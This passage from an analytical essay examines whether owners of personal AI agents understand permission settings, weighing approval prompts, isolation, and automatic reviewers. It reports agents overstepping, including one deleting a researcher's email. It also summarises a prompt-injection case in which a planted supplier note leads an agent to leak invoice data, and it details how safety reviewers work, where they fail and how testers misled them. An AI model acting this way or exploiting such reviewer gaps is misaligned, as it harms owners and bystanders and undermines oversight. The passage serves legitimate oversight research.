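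These people are evidence against the idea that owners have never heard of the risks, but weaker evidence against the idea that owners misunderstand their settings. Yue knew that agents can disobey, and afterwards she called the episode a rookie mistake, according to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails*. She had misjudged how reliably the agent would follow her instruction, and nothing suggests that she had knowingly accepted the loss of her mail. Owners who write about security in public are also probably better informed than those who don't, so their posts are weak evidence about someone who got the agent from a relative and has never seen its configuration.

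Researchers could separate ignorance from acceptance by asking owners what their agents can do and checking the answers against the settings. For example, they could ask whether the agent could delete every email tonight without asking first. Owners who wrongly answer "no" have misjudged their configuration. Those who correctly answer "yes" understand the permission, though they may have kept it out of inertia.

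The researchers could then show a random half of the owners what their agents can do, and offer all the owners a one-click way to restrict them. If the informed half tightened their settings much more often than the other half, that would mean many owners had kept their settings because they didn't know what their agents could do. If most owners in both halves declined, the better explanation would be that they accept the risk, since one click is too little effort to deter many people.

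Nobody appears to have run this experiment on personal agents. In the closest study, Li and colleagues report that more than 90% of the participants who perceived the risks said they would be more cautious in future. However, they said this shortly after an experiment designed to deceive them, and none had a setting of their own to change.

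## The view that users make a reasonable trade

An owner who knows the agent could delete all their email and still doesn't restrict it may be making a sensible choice. Approval prompts take time every day and serious damage is rare, so a person could reasonably accept a small risk to save many hours of work. Owners who reason this way should loosen permissions where little is at stake, tighten them where a mistake would do serious harm, and adopt any protection that takes almost no effort.

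### What owners get in return

Many owners want an agent to save them time, and one that keeps stopping for permission saves them little. In the posts that Ma and colleagues read closely, users who were pleased with OpenClaw's independence often described work they no longer had to do rather than better results. One user wrote, "Giving OpenClaw a pair of hands has freed up my hands!"

A prompt can also delay work for longer than the seconds it takes to answer. If the owner is asleep, the agent waits, and the request may expire unanswered. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use automatic review in Claude Code submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). The most productive programmers may have switched first, so fewer interruptions may not explain the whole difference.

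Most of what agents do is harmless. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a language model rated nearly a million actions by agents that the company's customers had built, and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually undo mistakes, so the share of irreversible actions is probably higher for a personal agent that sends mail all day.

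Serious damage seems rare in Claude Code too. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, only 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was as bad as deleting records from a live database. The rate is presumably much lower in unflagged sessions.

### Herley's case against security advice

The best-known version of this argument is older than AI agents. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, argued that it was economically rational for people to ignore advice about passwords, suspicious links and browser warnings, because following it cost them more than the attacks did. Security experts had tended to blame laziness or ignorance.

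Suppose an attack harms a fraction *p* of users each year and each victim loses an amount *H*. Advice that lowers *p* by Δ*p* saves the average user Δ*p* × *H* a year, and it makes sense only if the effort of following it for a year is worth less than that. Everyone who follows the advice makes the effort every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim to phishing each year and assumed that each victim lost 10 hours sorting it out. That averages 2.2 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year. Even if the checks stopped every phishing attack, they would take 164 times as long as the clean-up they prevented.

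Herley thought experts missed this because they described the worst case, while users responded to what usually happened. When an attack hits one person in 270 each year, a victim's loss is 270 times the average loss per user. Advice also accumulates. One US government list had 51 tips, but most people can put only limited effort into security, and nobody had told them which tips mattered most.

Herley inferred this "implicit" calculation from what people did, and the paper doesn't show that anyone made it consciously. Herley estimated costs and benefits for the whole population because they were hard to estimate for an individual. The minute a day was an assumption. Herley accepted that much of the advice had some benefit, and added a note that the paper should not encourage anyone to ignore security policies.

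Two of Herley's premises fit personal agents poorly. There was at least an estimate of how many people fell for phishing, but nobody knows how often personal agents cause serious harm. Banks also absorbed most losses from online fraud, and US rules capped a customer's liability at $50 for unauthorised transfers reported within two days. But a bank might not treat a payment as unauthorised if the owner gave the agent the login, and it can't restore deleted photographs.

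### A year of approval prompts

The same reasoning can give a rough cost for approval prompts. Suppose an owner answers 50 a day, spends 10 seconds on each and uses the agent 250 days a year. That takes about 35 hours a year, which at $30 an hour comes to about $1,040.

The benefit of prompts depends on the share of dangerous actions that the owner stops. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6%. If the owner does the same, prompts prevent 13.6% of the losses that would otherwise occur, so they justify their $1,040 annual cost only if those losses would exceed about $7,700 a year ($1,040 ÷ 0.136).

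The table shows how this threshold changes with the catch rate and how often losses of different sizes would have to happen without prompts to justify the time.

| Catch rate | Yearly losses needed to break even | If each loss is $1,000 | If each loss is $10,000 | If each loss is $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20,800 | 21 a year | 2 a year | 1 every 5 years |
| 13.6% | $7,700 | 8 a year | 1 every 16 months | 1 every 13 years |
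| 50% | $2,100 | 2 a year | 1 every 5 years | 1 every 48 years |
| 100% | $1,040 | 1 a year | 1 every 10 years | 1 every 96 years |

The testers' catch rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The 50% row matches a crude estimate, based on browser warnings, of the catch rate people might achieve when their own files are at risk. A freelancer whose agent handles client files might plausibly face a $10,000 loss every three years. For that freelancer, the prompts would be worth answering at a catch rate of 50% but not at 13.6%. The decision therefore depends heavily on the catch rate, which nobody has measured outside a test.

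Whether the trade is reasonable also depends on how often the agent asks for approval. Fifty prompts a day is modest for a programmer. Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, so over five days that would be roughly one prompt every five minutes. Someone who gives OpenClaw a few errands a day might see five prompts a day, which would cost about $104 a year and lower the threshold at a 13.6% catch rate to about $770. The case for doing without prompts is much weaker for this person than for programmers, who supply most of the data.

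The calculation assumes that owners catch large and small dangers equally often. If they check requests to delete things more carefully, as most of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they did, prompts prevent more of the losses than the catch rate suggests. But the calculation leaves out the time the agent spends waiting for an answer.

### Limiting the damage in advance

Owners can also reduce the damage a mistake does, which is *H* in Herley's terms. A $600 spare computer and ten hours of setup at $30 an hour come to $900. That is less than a year of prompts costs in the example above, and the protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

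| Measure | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Spare computer | Files and saved logins on the owner's main machine | Accounts connected to the agent, and possibly other devices on the home network |
| Rented server | The same files and logins, and the home network | Connected accounts, and the gateway if the internet can reach it |
| Separate accounts | The owner's own mail, calendar and contacts | Anything people share with the agent |
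| Spending cap | Money above the limit | Everything except money |
| Backups | Files that the agent deletes or damages | Private data that leaks and messages already sent |

No survey has measured how many owners do any of this. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that "many users" installed OpenClaw on dedicated machines to protect private data and that Mac minis sold out, but it gives no numbers. According to MacDailyNews (2026), Apple CEO Tim Cook told investors in late April 2026 that Mac mini and Mac Studio supplies might take several months to catch up with demand, and he attributed the shortage to agentic AI.

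People evidently bought computers for their agents, but we can't tell why from a shortage. An agent that works all night needs a machine that stays on, and some owners want hardware that can run a model locally. A new Mac also does little to isolate an agent if its owner signs in to all their usual accounts on it.

Reddit comments are better evidence of what security-minded users recommend. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) collected 543 suggestions from comments on 162 posts about OpenClaw's security. Limiting the agent's access made up 27% of them, and isolating it, for example in a container or virtual machine, another 17%. Human oversight, including approval before risky actions, made up only 10%. One commenter advised giving the agent "its own GitHub token that only allows it to create pull requests".

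These figures are shares of the advice given, and people often recommend precautions they don't take. The commenters had also chosen to join discussions about security. Still, they mostly suggested limits an owner can set in advance, which fits the idea that informed users would rather restrict an agent once than supervise it all day. Microsoft also advised people evaluating OpenClaw to use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, according to webhosting.today's *Four tiers of OpenClaw hosting* (2026).

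Owners seem to have struggled most with spending limits. By default, OpenClaw wakes the agent every half hour to check whether there is anything to do. One Reddit user discovered they had been "paying Sonnet rates for 48 heartbeats a day" (Sonnet is one of Anthropic's paid models). Another set an alert at 40,000 tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, and still saw single messages exceed 100,000. Alerts only report spending, so stopping it requires something like a prepaid balance. One user reported getting more use out of a $40 monthly subscription than out of accounts costing $100, and others switched to an agent that uses fewer tokens. These changes can lower the bill for the model, but they don't limit purchases the agent makes with the owner's card.

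Isolating an agent takes continuing work. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because the user has to configure each new capability. An owner who wants the agent to handle one more service has to create another limited account or connect the real one, and connecting the real one is usually quicker.

### When the agent gets the real accounts

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers ran each OpenClaw agent on its own rented virtual machine and gave it its own email account. They note that this lets a user grant access one service at a time, such as permission to read a Google calendar but not change it. Such an agent could still send emails that embarrass its owner, but it couldn't search the owner's inbox.

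*LivePI* (2026), a test of how well agents resist prompt injection, also ran OpenClaw on a rented server, but its agent could read an inbox, send mail to anyone and transfer cryptocurrency from a wallet. If an owner copied this setup with their own accounts, the files on their laptop would be safe, but an attacker could use a planted email to reach their correspondence and savings. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* warns that an agent isolated in a sandbox can still misuse anything it has permission to reach.

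Moving the agent to a rented server to protect family photographs can expose the agent's control panel. *ASTELD* lists cloud deployment among the reasons gateways end up open to the internet.

The most useful jobs tend to need real accounts. Every's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes an agent that a couple uses to order groceries, book evenings out and track their nanny's hours. The newsletter also describes an entrepreneur whose agent has its own bank account and cryptocurrency wallet. Separate accounts are a sensible way to limit losses, provided the owner keeps little money in them. The couple's agent needs some way to pay and some access to their plans, so isolation can protect less of what they care about. The Reddit users who kept giving their agents access to more accounts were gradually giving up the same protection.

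### Watching instead of approving

Some people who turn off prompts may still supervise the agent by watching it work. In Anthropic's autonomy study, experienced users let Claude Code run with all actions automatically approved about twice as often as new users did. But they also interrupted it more often. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (the work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops), and more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

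Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent proceed and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users gave up less oversight than the growth in automatic approval suggests, and their trade looks more reasonable.

Interruptions may also have increased because experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the rise as small, and even experienced users let 91% of turns run without interruption. Both trends describe groups of users, so the people who interrupted more may not have been the ones who approved everything automatically.

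The reasons people interrupt Claude matter more than the rate, and they seem to do it mainly to get better work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but none of these five most common reasons was specifically about danger.

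Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This also suggests that how often users interrupt depends largely on how well the work is going.

Watching an agent works better for programming than for most of what a personal agent does. A programmer can run tests and discard a bad change before anyone else sees it. Someone who texts OpenClaw a task and puts the phone away isn't watching, and interrupting the agent can't unsend an email. Even an owner who is watching may fail to stop the agent in time, as Summer Yue did.

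### When other people bear the cost

A trade that is good for an owner can be bad for everyone else. Suppose an agent without prompts would cause expected losses of $2,000 a year to its owner and $8,000 to the owner's clients and friends. At a catch rate of 13.6%, answering prompts would take more of the owner's time than it saved. But the combined loss of $10,000 is above the $7,700 threshold, so the prompts would be worthwhile if the owner counted everyone's losses.

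Herley complained that users spent effort on precautions against losses that banks would mostly have covered. When the owner of a personal agent skips precautions, the owner saves effort but other people may be harmed. A mailbox contains other people's secrets, and the nanny whose hours the couple's agent tracks may have had no say in its permissions. Jin and colleagues warn that in a shared household, a common memory file or browser session can leak one person's information to another even when their chats are separate. Running the agent on a spare computer doesn't protect these people if the agent still has their messages.

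### Rare, very large losses

Averages can also be a poor guide for someone who can't afford the worst case. A 2% yearly chance of losing $100,000 has an expected cost of $2,000, well below the $7,700 threshold. A household with $20,000 in savings might still want to insure against that loss, just as people insure their homes even though premiums exceed the average payout.

However, approval prompts would do little to prevent a disaster. At a catch rate of 13.6%, answering 50 prompts a day for a year would reduce the chance of disaster from 2% to about 1.7%. Keeping the agent away from the account that holds the savings would remove most of that risk, so the possibility of ruin is a much stronger reason to limit access than to answer prompts.

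Owners also learn little from months without trouble about attacks that could hit many of them at once. According to webhosting.today, attackers exploited an OpenClaw flaw known as ClawBleed, which let any web page silently take over a running agent and execute commands. Even a careful owner could not have accounted for this flaw by estimating risk from their agent's past mistakes.

### Owners who never made the comparison

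A choice can turn out to be reasonable even if the person never weighed the risks and benefits. U-Zyn Chua, a software engineer, argues in *Who is OpenClaw for?* that people who are technical enough to install OpenClaw are often not technical enough to understand what they have given it access to. This is one person's opinion, but OpenClaw is easy to install, since a single command starts a guided setup. Someone who doesn't know that the agent can run any command can't have decided that the risk was worth taking.

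Herley's method can't distinguish owners who chose not to follow the advice from those who had never heard it or had simply kept the default. Herley took users' behaviour as evidence that they had found the advice not worth the effort, but all of these owners would behave the same way.

Protections that take little effort are a better test of this view, because refusing them saves almost no time. A deny rule takes a minute to write and interrupts nobody, so we would often expect programmers who weighed effort against risk to use one to forbid things they would never want. Only 1.1% of the settings files in UpGuard's sample had any deny rules. Some programmers may keep such rules in other files, but the figure still suggests that many never considered what they wanted to rule out.

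Owners who rent a server to keep an agent away from their files have clearly thought about what they could lose. If they let the agent run commands there without asking for approval, they are probably making the kind of trade Herley described. Another owner may have the same command settings because a friend installed OpenClaw on the family laptop and nobody has looked at the settings since.

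## Whether people judge well when asked about the right actions

Suppose an agent asked its owner about five important actions a week instead of fifty routine ones a day. If habituation is the main problem, the owner would read the five prompts and mostly answer them well. If people misjudge risk, the change would help much less, because they would misunderstand the five prompts too. If owners are making a reasonable trade-off, they should welcome a few questions about serious mistakes. If people can answer such questions well, agents should ask fewer and better ones. Otherwise, agents should rely on a fixed limit or an automatic reviewer.

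Researchers often conflate whether people want to be asked about an agent's actions, whether they answer carefully, and whether they answer correctly. Someone can insist on approving every email, read each one closely, and still send a client's bank details to a stranger because the approval prompt didn't show the attachment. Researchers have also used different standards for a correct answer, including the task the person set, the data the job required, and what the same person answered on other occasions.

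### What students wanted to approve

For *Assistant or Actor?*, researchers at Virginia Tech chose 20 computer science undergraduates from 64 students who answered a screening survey. All 20 had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw. They did the same five tasks with OpenClaw in the same order. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven scales, three of which appear here.

| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
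|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted OpenClaw to ask first far more when sending the email than on any other task, and the difference is much too large to be chance. They also trusted it least with the email. The file check had the highest stakes, since a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version of graded work, but it was the task on which students least wanted to be asked. In that task, the agent only named a file, and the student would still have to submit it.

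The researchers suggest that people want to be consulted when an action is irreversible and other people will see it, and that high stakes alone are not enough. They caution that the email and the file check differed in several ways, including the kind of action and its social consequences, so the ratings can't show which difference mattered. Irreversibility is also a doubtful explanation because the researchers had classed both tasks as irreversible. The ratings are at least as consistent with students objecting to the agent taking the final step itself.

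The students also rated the email the least successful piece of work, which may more simply explain some of the lost trust. The email also came second for every student, so it was the first time they saw OpenClaw do something that reached another person.

The students wanted to be asked about the email, but this did not mean they wanted to supervise everything. Their ratings of how much supervision the agent needed, and of how much they wanted to check results by hand, did not differ reliably between tasks. In an early stage of *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the eight participants were similarly content with fewer confirmations when the agent was accurate, and one said checking every step would be worse than doing the job alone.

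### Regret over a good email

The Virginia Tech researchers use "delegation regret" to mean the dissatisfaction people feel when an agent competently does something they would not have authorised. It was strongest after OpenClaw sent an email without asking. All 20 students mentioned this, and 18 wanted to see the email first, though most thought it was adequate. Eight were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them.

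It is debatable whether the email was unauthorised, since the task was to write and send it. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the message but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions" before a person had reviewed them. This student did not regard requesting a task as consent to its last step. If many owners feel the same way, an instruction in the chat is a poor guide to what they will permit.

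The unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers asked after each task what had been most confusing or risky, which prompts people to name a danger. They also used a version of OpenClaw that showed no draft before sending. They argue that the students would have been more uncomfortable with real accounts, since everyone knew the email was going to a test address, and they expect less technical people to want at least as much confirmation. Both predictions are plausible, but the study didn't test them.

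The 4.65 measures how much students wanted to be asked. No student answered an approval prompt, so the score doesn't show whether they would have read the draft closely or noticed a mistake in it.

### Choosing to be asked, then saying yes

Yan's experiment with an imaginary assistant examined both when people wanted to be asked and how they answered. Before the simulated day began, a third group of 35 people set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 people chose it for all four.

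These rules sent 199 overreaching actions to an approval prompt, and people approved 133 (67%) of them. The group that had to answer a prompt about every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones. Even counting the actions their "never" rules blocked automatically, the people who wrote rules stopped only 40% of overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the other group.

One overreaching action was the purchase of a $25 airport lounge pass. Among the rule-writers, 19 of the 31 who saw the prompt approved the purchase, compared with 11 of 34 people in the group that got every prompt. The four rule-writers who saw no prompt may have been stricter, but even if all four had refused, the approval rate among rule-writers would have been 54%, compared with 32% in the other group.

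Some of the difference may come from recruitment, because Yan added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. Writing the rules may also have made people feel they were already protected, though that is a guess. In any case, people who asked to be consulted often approved things they had not requested.

Yan counted an answer as correct if it kept the assistant to the assigned task, which is not always what a person wants. In the group that saw every prompt, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Both actions went beyond the task, but people seem to have judged them by what could go wrong. That is a sensible way to answer, even though Yan counted approving a harmless phone call as an error.

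### Plans and single commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans for a task but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic attributes the gap to users approving requests reflexively. If that is right, an agent would get better answers by asking one large question instead of many small ones.

Plans may be wrong more often than single commands. A plan contains many choices, and the user may dislike any of them, whereas a single command usually carries out something the user has already agreed to. Suppose a job takes 16 commands and the user has a 3% chance of refusing each one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Users could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures while checking every step equally carefully.

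Rejecting a plan also takes little effort and happens before Claude has done any work, while refusing a command interrupts a job already under way. Rejection is probably the normal way to ask for a better plan. A user might reject a plan because they forgot to mention a requirement, even if the plan poses no danger. The people who see the most plans may also be more careful than other users, or have harder tasks.

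Rejection rates don't measure how carefully people decide or whether they decide correctly. To find out whether people judge plans better than single prompts, researchers would have to put the same dangerous step in both and compare how often people catch it. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers planted dangerous commands only in single prompts.

Most of these users are probably programmers. Plans could help non-programmers more, since a plan in ordinary language is easier to understand than a command. But a plan to "sort the Downloads folder and remove duplicates" would sound fine even if the agent then wrote a script that deleted the wrong files.

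### What the prompt leaves out

Some approval prompts don't contain enough information for anyone to answer correctly. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoice rows.

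The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. Each group of 20 saw a different kind of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
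| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

This experiment measured correct answers and also gives some evidence of care. People who saw more information took longer and did better on questions about what was happening, with scores rising from 57% for the shortest prompt to 82% for the last. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts, and the difference between the last two prompts could be chance. The first two prompts did not show the user's restriction, so many of the wrong answers probably reflect missing information more than bad judgement.

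The results support asking fuller questions, but only about a few actions. At 33 seconds each, fifty prompts a day would take nearly half an hour. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the violations. They also had more reason to be suspicious than an ordinary owner, because half of what they saw was bad.

People can also see all the relevant text but pay attention to something else. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), 48% of participants preferred an agent's reply or considered both replies equally good, although the agent's reply gave away more private information. As a result, leakage rose from 15.7% to 38.4%, or to 55.0% counting cases where people liked both replies. The students most wanted to review outgoing email, but this result suggests that people who read a draft may still miss the private details in it, perhaps because it is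 well written.

### Sharing data with an imagined assistant

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked a larger sample of the general public what an assistant should be allowed to know. They recruited 205 American adults online and kept the answers of 203. Participants read short invented situations in which they were training a future personal assistant. In five questions, they picked the tools and data it would need for a request, such as retrieving last year's tax filing.

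In another 20 questions, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool. They could choose to always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share. A quarter of these questions included data that the request didn't require. The researchers warned participants about this and had asked about their privacy concerns beforehand to make them more alert.

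On average, people chose "always" 34% of the time and "never" 11% of the time. More than half the time, they chose to have the assistant keep asking. As in Yan's experiment, people preferred to postpone the decision.

How often people chose "always" depended heavily on the subject of the request. They chose it for 56% of requests about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance. Their choices also varied with the source of the data within a subject. For travel, people gave permanent access to calendar data 44% of the time and to files in cloud storage, such as passport scans, 18% of the time. Older participants chose "always" less often, and people more familiar with AI chose it more often.

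People's stated worries only sometimes predicted their choices. Those who named travel as a privacy concern chose "always" for 20% of travel requests, compared with 36% among all participants. Naming finance as a concern made almost no difference. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) used answers from this study and four others to test whether language models could predict people's choices, and found that stated privacy attitudes were often not the best predictor.

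Wu and colleagues also measured correctness by checking whether participants shared exactly the data a tool needed. No participant did this for every item, and fewer than a fifth did it for at least 90% of items. Participants shared too much considerably more often than too little. However, they withheld a child's name 65% of the time. The researchers count this as a mistake whenever the tool needed the name, though many parents would disagree.

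Comparing the two sets of questions helps explain why people overshared. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. Misunderstanding the job therefore explains much of the oversharing. Participants who knowingly shared unnecessary data may not have cared about it, or may have answered carelessly, since none of their real data was at risk.

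Wu and colleagues take the 78% as evidence that people believe an agent even when it is wrong. But these participants had marked the data as necessary themselves, so they may have been following their own mistaken judgement.

### Whether the situation changes the answer

Asking an owner once is enough if their answer would always be the same, but if it depends on the situation, a saved permission will often be wrong. Two studies of Android phones tested how much people's answers depend on the situation.

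The earlier study, *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015), gave 36 people modified phones to use for a week. The phones logged each time an app used protected data and saved occasional screenshots. Afterwards the researchers went through 423 of these requests with the participants, who said they would have blocked 35% of them. They would have blocked 29% when the app was visible on the screen and 43% when it was running unseen. Their most common reason for blocking was that the app didn't need the data for its job.

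The participants had little idea what the apps had been doing. The researchers asked them to pick the answer from five options before revealing it. People were right only 24% of the time about the requests they went on to reject, barely better than guessing, and 44% of the time about requests they would have allowed. They could form an opinion about a request once somebody explained it, but they would rarely have noticed the problem on their own.

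The later study suggests that the situation matters to only some people. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) followed 131 people for about a month each. Roughly once a day, they answered a phone prompt about whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. They wanted to refuse 60% of the time. About 47% (the "Contextuals") gave mixed answers that depended partly on whether the app was visible. The other 53% (the "Defaulters") allowed or refused nearly everything.

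That split results partly from how the groups were defined. The researchers classed people as Defaulters if they refused fewer than 10% or more than 90% of requests, and someone who refuses 95% can't vary their answers much with the situation. Defaulters also aren't necessarily careless, since some may have thought it through and decided to refuse almost every request for personal data.

In the researchers' simulation, reusing a person's first answer to a permission request, as newer phones do, matched 93% of a typical Defaulter's later answers but only 64% of a typical Contextual's. OpenClaw's "allow always" probably also suits people with fixed preferences better than people who judge case by case.

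Both phone studies measured what people wanted to allow, with no standard of correctness apart from each person's own preference. Answers that vary with the situation suggest some thought, but they are weak evidence of care. The answers also had no effect on the phone, so people lost nothing by refusing, which probably raised the 60% refusal rate.

*Contextual Permission Models for Better Privacy Protection*, by Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues, describes a later test with 38 people in which refusals did take effect. The phones became much more restrictive, and the participants reported no problems using them. However, the system sometimes gave an app invented data instead of refusing. A game that uses location for advertising works just as well with a false one, but an agent can't book a flight with a false passport number. Owners of personal agents therefore have a stronger reason to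 grant access than these phone users did.

A personal agent also does much of its work out of sight, often while the owner is asleep or busy. Phone users most often wanted to block apps when the apps were working out of sight, and that was also when they were worst at guessing what an app was doing.

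## Whether an automatic reviewer should decide in the user's place

An automatic reviewer, a model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place, can handle approval prompts while the user is asleep. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer stopped 89% of planted dangerous commands, while paid testers stopped 13.6%. But most reviewers apply the same rules to everyone, even though people differ a lot in what they want an agent to do.

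### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's auto mode checks each action in a fixed order. It applies the user's saved rules first. A deny rule blocks the action, a narrow allow rule usually lets it run, and an "ask" rule prompts the user. Claude Code then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the user's working folder. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewer.

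Anthropic explained in March that the reviewer works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons step by step before making a final decision. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by the company's employees, and the second brought that down to 0.4%.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve its actions. It also withholds the contents of web pages and files, which might contain planted instructions. A separate check scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The drawback is that if an agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

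By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as running downloaded code, changing live systems and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Users can lift many of these blocks by explicitly asking for the action and naming the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

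Suppose a user asks Claude Code to tidy the Downloads folder, and it writes a script, `tidy.py`, that sorts files and deletes duplicates. The automatic reviewer is instructed to judge a script by what it does, regardless of how the command that runs it looks. The user's request didn't mention deletion, so under its rules the reviewer should block the script. An approval prompt would have shown the user only `python3 tidy.py`.

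When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and either looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to approval prompts. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. If nobody is there to ask, Claude Code refuses the action and Claude carries on with the rest of the job.

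### Mistakes about consent

Anthropic also tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. The full two-stage reviewer missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed 6.6%, so Anthropic accepted a higher miss rate in return for fewer false alarms.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions during their sessions, so the reviewer would have let through things that an attentive person stopped. However, the collection leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, where a reviewer would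 help most.

False alarms can outnumber correct blocks even if the reviewer stops only 0.4% of harmless actions. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, 10,000 actions include ten dangerous ones. The reviewer stops about eight of those and about 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six are mistakes. After most of these mistakes, the agent tries again and the user is unaffected. But Claude Code lists recent blocks so that the user can approve them, and someone who finds that nearly every entry is harmless may start approving them without looking.

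In auto mode, if the user states a restriction in chat, such as "wait until I review", the reviewer blocks matching actions until the user lifts it. Summer Yue's agent had no such check when it began deleting her email. But the reviewer rereads the conversation each time, so compaction can remove the restriction for both the reviewer and the agent. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

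Anthropic has since given the reviewer a newer model and more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases, and Anthropic reports that the resulting fixes cut the reviewer's miss rate from 12% to 7%. The August announcement doesn't update the 17% miss rate for real actions.

### Codex and OpenClaw

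Codex runs commands in a sandbox, and its reviewer checks only those that need to leave it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. All but 720 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer refused seven of the 720. Codex found another way to do four, and the other three reached the user. With manual approval, Codex would have stopped to ask the user 720 times. Automatic review probably wouldn't reduce interruptions as much for a personal agent, because sending mail and booking tables mostly happen outside any sandbox.

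OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped, but testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action. OpenAI says the reviewer takes this approval into account but can still refuse.

OpenClaw's "auto" mode gives the reviewer less authority. According to OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, the reviewer can approve only one low-risk command at a time, and anything unclear goes to the owner. *Safer Than YOLO* lists the command, the folder and some technical details as the reviewer's inputs, but not the owner's request or the contents of a script. The reviewer may therefore have too little information to judge `python3 tidy.py` and should pass it to the owner. An owner who runs many scripts would probably get more approval prompts than a Claude Code user doing the same work.

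OpenClaw's documentation recommends "auto" for coding agents that need access to the computer, but the developers did not make it the default when they introduced it. Someone who installs OpenClaw and changes nothing still has no reviewer. Local Codex sessions run through OpenClaw also have no reviewer by default, unless Codex's own system requirements forbid unreviewed access.

### From an option to the default

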